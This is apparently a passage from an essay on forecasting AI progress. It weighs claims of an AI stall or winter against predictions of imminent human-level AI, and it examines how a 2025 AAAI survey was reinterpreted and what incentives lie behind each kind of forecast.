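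The precedent also affects how people read ordinary news. In June 2024, Marcus's *First sign of GenAI Winter?* linked to a report that seed funding (the earliest investment in startups) for generative AI had dropped. According to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, the generative AI industry raised $56 billion in venture capital that year.

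The slump of the late 1980s gives some support to the argument from precedent, but Chauvet's sixty years of history contain at most two complete cycles, too few to establish a pattern. Memories of past winters can also discourage people from making predictions. AAAI recounts that researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future and left the subject to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom.

### Loose words and the AAAI survey

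A critic who names no quantity or date can repeat the same forecast after every new model. The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is especially vague. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) notes that researchers dispute even the ideas of intelligence and generality on which the term depends. Vague wording explains how critics can keep repeating a forecast, but not why they made it in the first place. Nobody seems to have studied how often critics reuse a forecast that has failed.

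Other people can also make a claim less precise when they repeat it, as happened with a survey AAAI published in March 2025. Of its 475 respondents, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and about 20% were students. Asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". But respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other AI with a body, so the 76% may refer to fewer than 475 people.

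AAAI asked whether one method would lead to AGI, not whether AI would keep improving, how fast, or for how long. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect large gains every year, either because those gains would fall short of AGI or because they would come from new methods. Many respondents did think other methods were needed. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques required for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. In its chapter on robots, the AAAI panel saw no intrinsic obstacle so far to machines with human-level abilities.

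Live Science recast the result as a "dead end" and replaced "current AI approaches" with the narrower category of large language models. Voss cited it nineteen months later alongside Dettmers's forecast of a stall.

### Who gains from each forecast

Critics can win attention and sell books by announcing that AI has hit a wall, while companies that deny any limit can raise money to build larger models. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. AAAI mentions a similar suspicion that companies emphasize extreme outcomes for their own benefit, but questions whether they gain by suggesting that their technology will end humanity.

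These incentives don't match people's opinions very neatly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book critical of AI (Prospect), but neither is predicting a plateau. Some people who expect rapid progress also have books to sell. In *The Problem* (August 2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues declined to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. The post also mentioned a forthcoming book by two of their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that such AI could wipe out humanity.

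Academics may also have an interest in predicting stagnation, since few can afford to train the largest models and their work becomes more important if scaling is not enough. But Bar-Hillel had little obvious reason to attack the field he had worked in. A financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. For example, Altman needed investors when he said there was no wall, and AI did keep improving.

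### Fast progress, slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor are skeptical about how quickly AI will change society. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compared AI to electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on November 10, 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote that they expect AI capabilities "to continue improving quickly". They think the effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations can change.

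They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but new drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. They don't regard that delay as fixed, and want researchers to ask whether drug testing could become faster.

They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. But they plan to repeat the test with newer models and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

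People who expect superintelligence would object that a sufficiently capable system could remove many of these obstacles itself. The forecast of slow effects is also hard to score because Kapoor and colleagues don't say how slow they will be. But it differs from a forecast of a plateau. If test scores keep rising through 2027, Dettmers will be wrong, while Kapoor and colleagues will be right about capabilities and could still be right about the effects.

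### Human-level AI, always soon

Forecasts of imminent human-level AI have recurred for as long as forecasts of a stall. In 1960 Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. Voss reports that in January 2026 Kokotajlo put superintelligence at around 2034, because progress had been "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

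Some of the same errors may lead to both kinds of forecast. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes the mistaken belief that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. Computers mastered chess long before they could navigate a crowded sidewalk. Someone who believes this may see a program win a mathematics medal and conclude that it will soon be able to do everything else. The participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment made a similar inference, raising their estimates of ChatGPT most when it solved a problem that people find hard.

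The term "AGI" is also vague enough that optimists can repeat a failed forecast with a later date. But their failed forecasts are poor evidence that AI will stall, because predictions of a stall can fail too.
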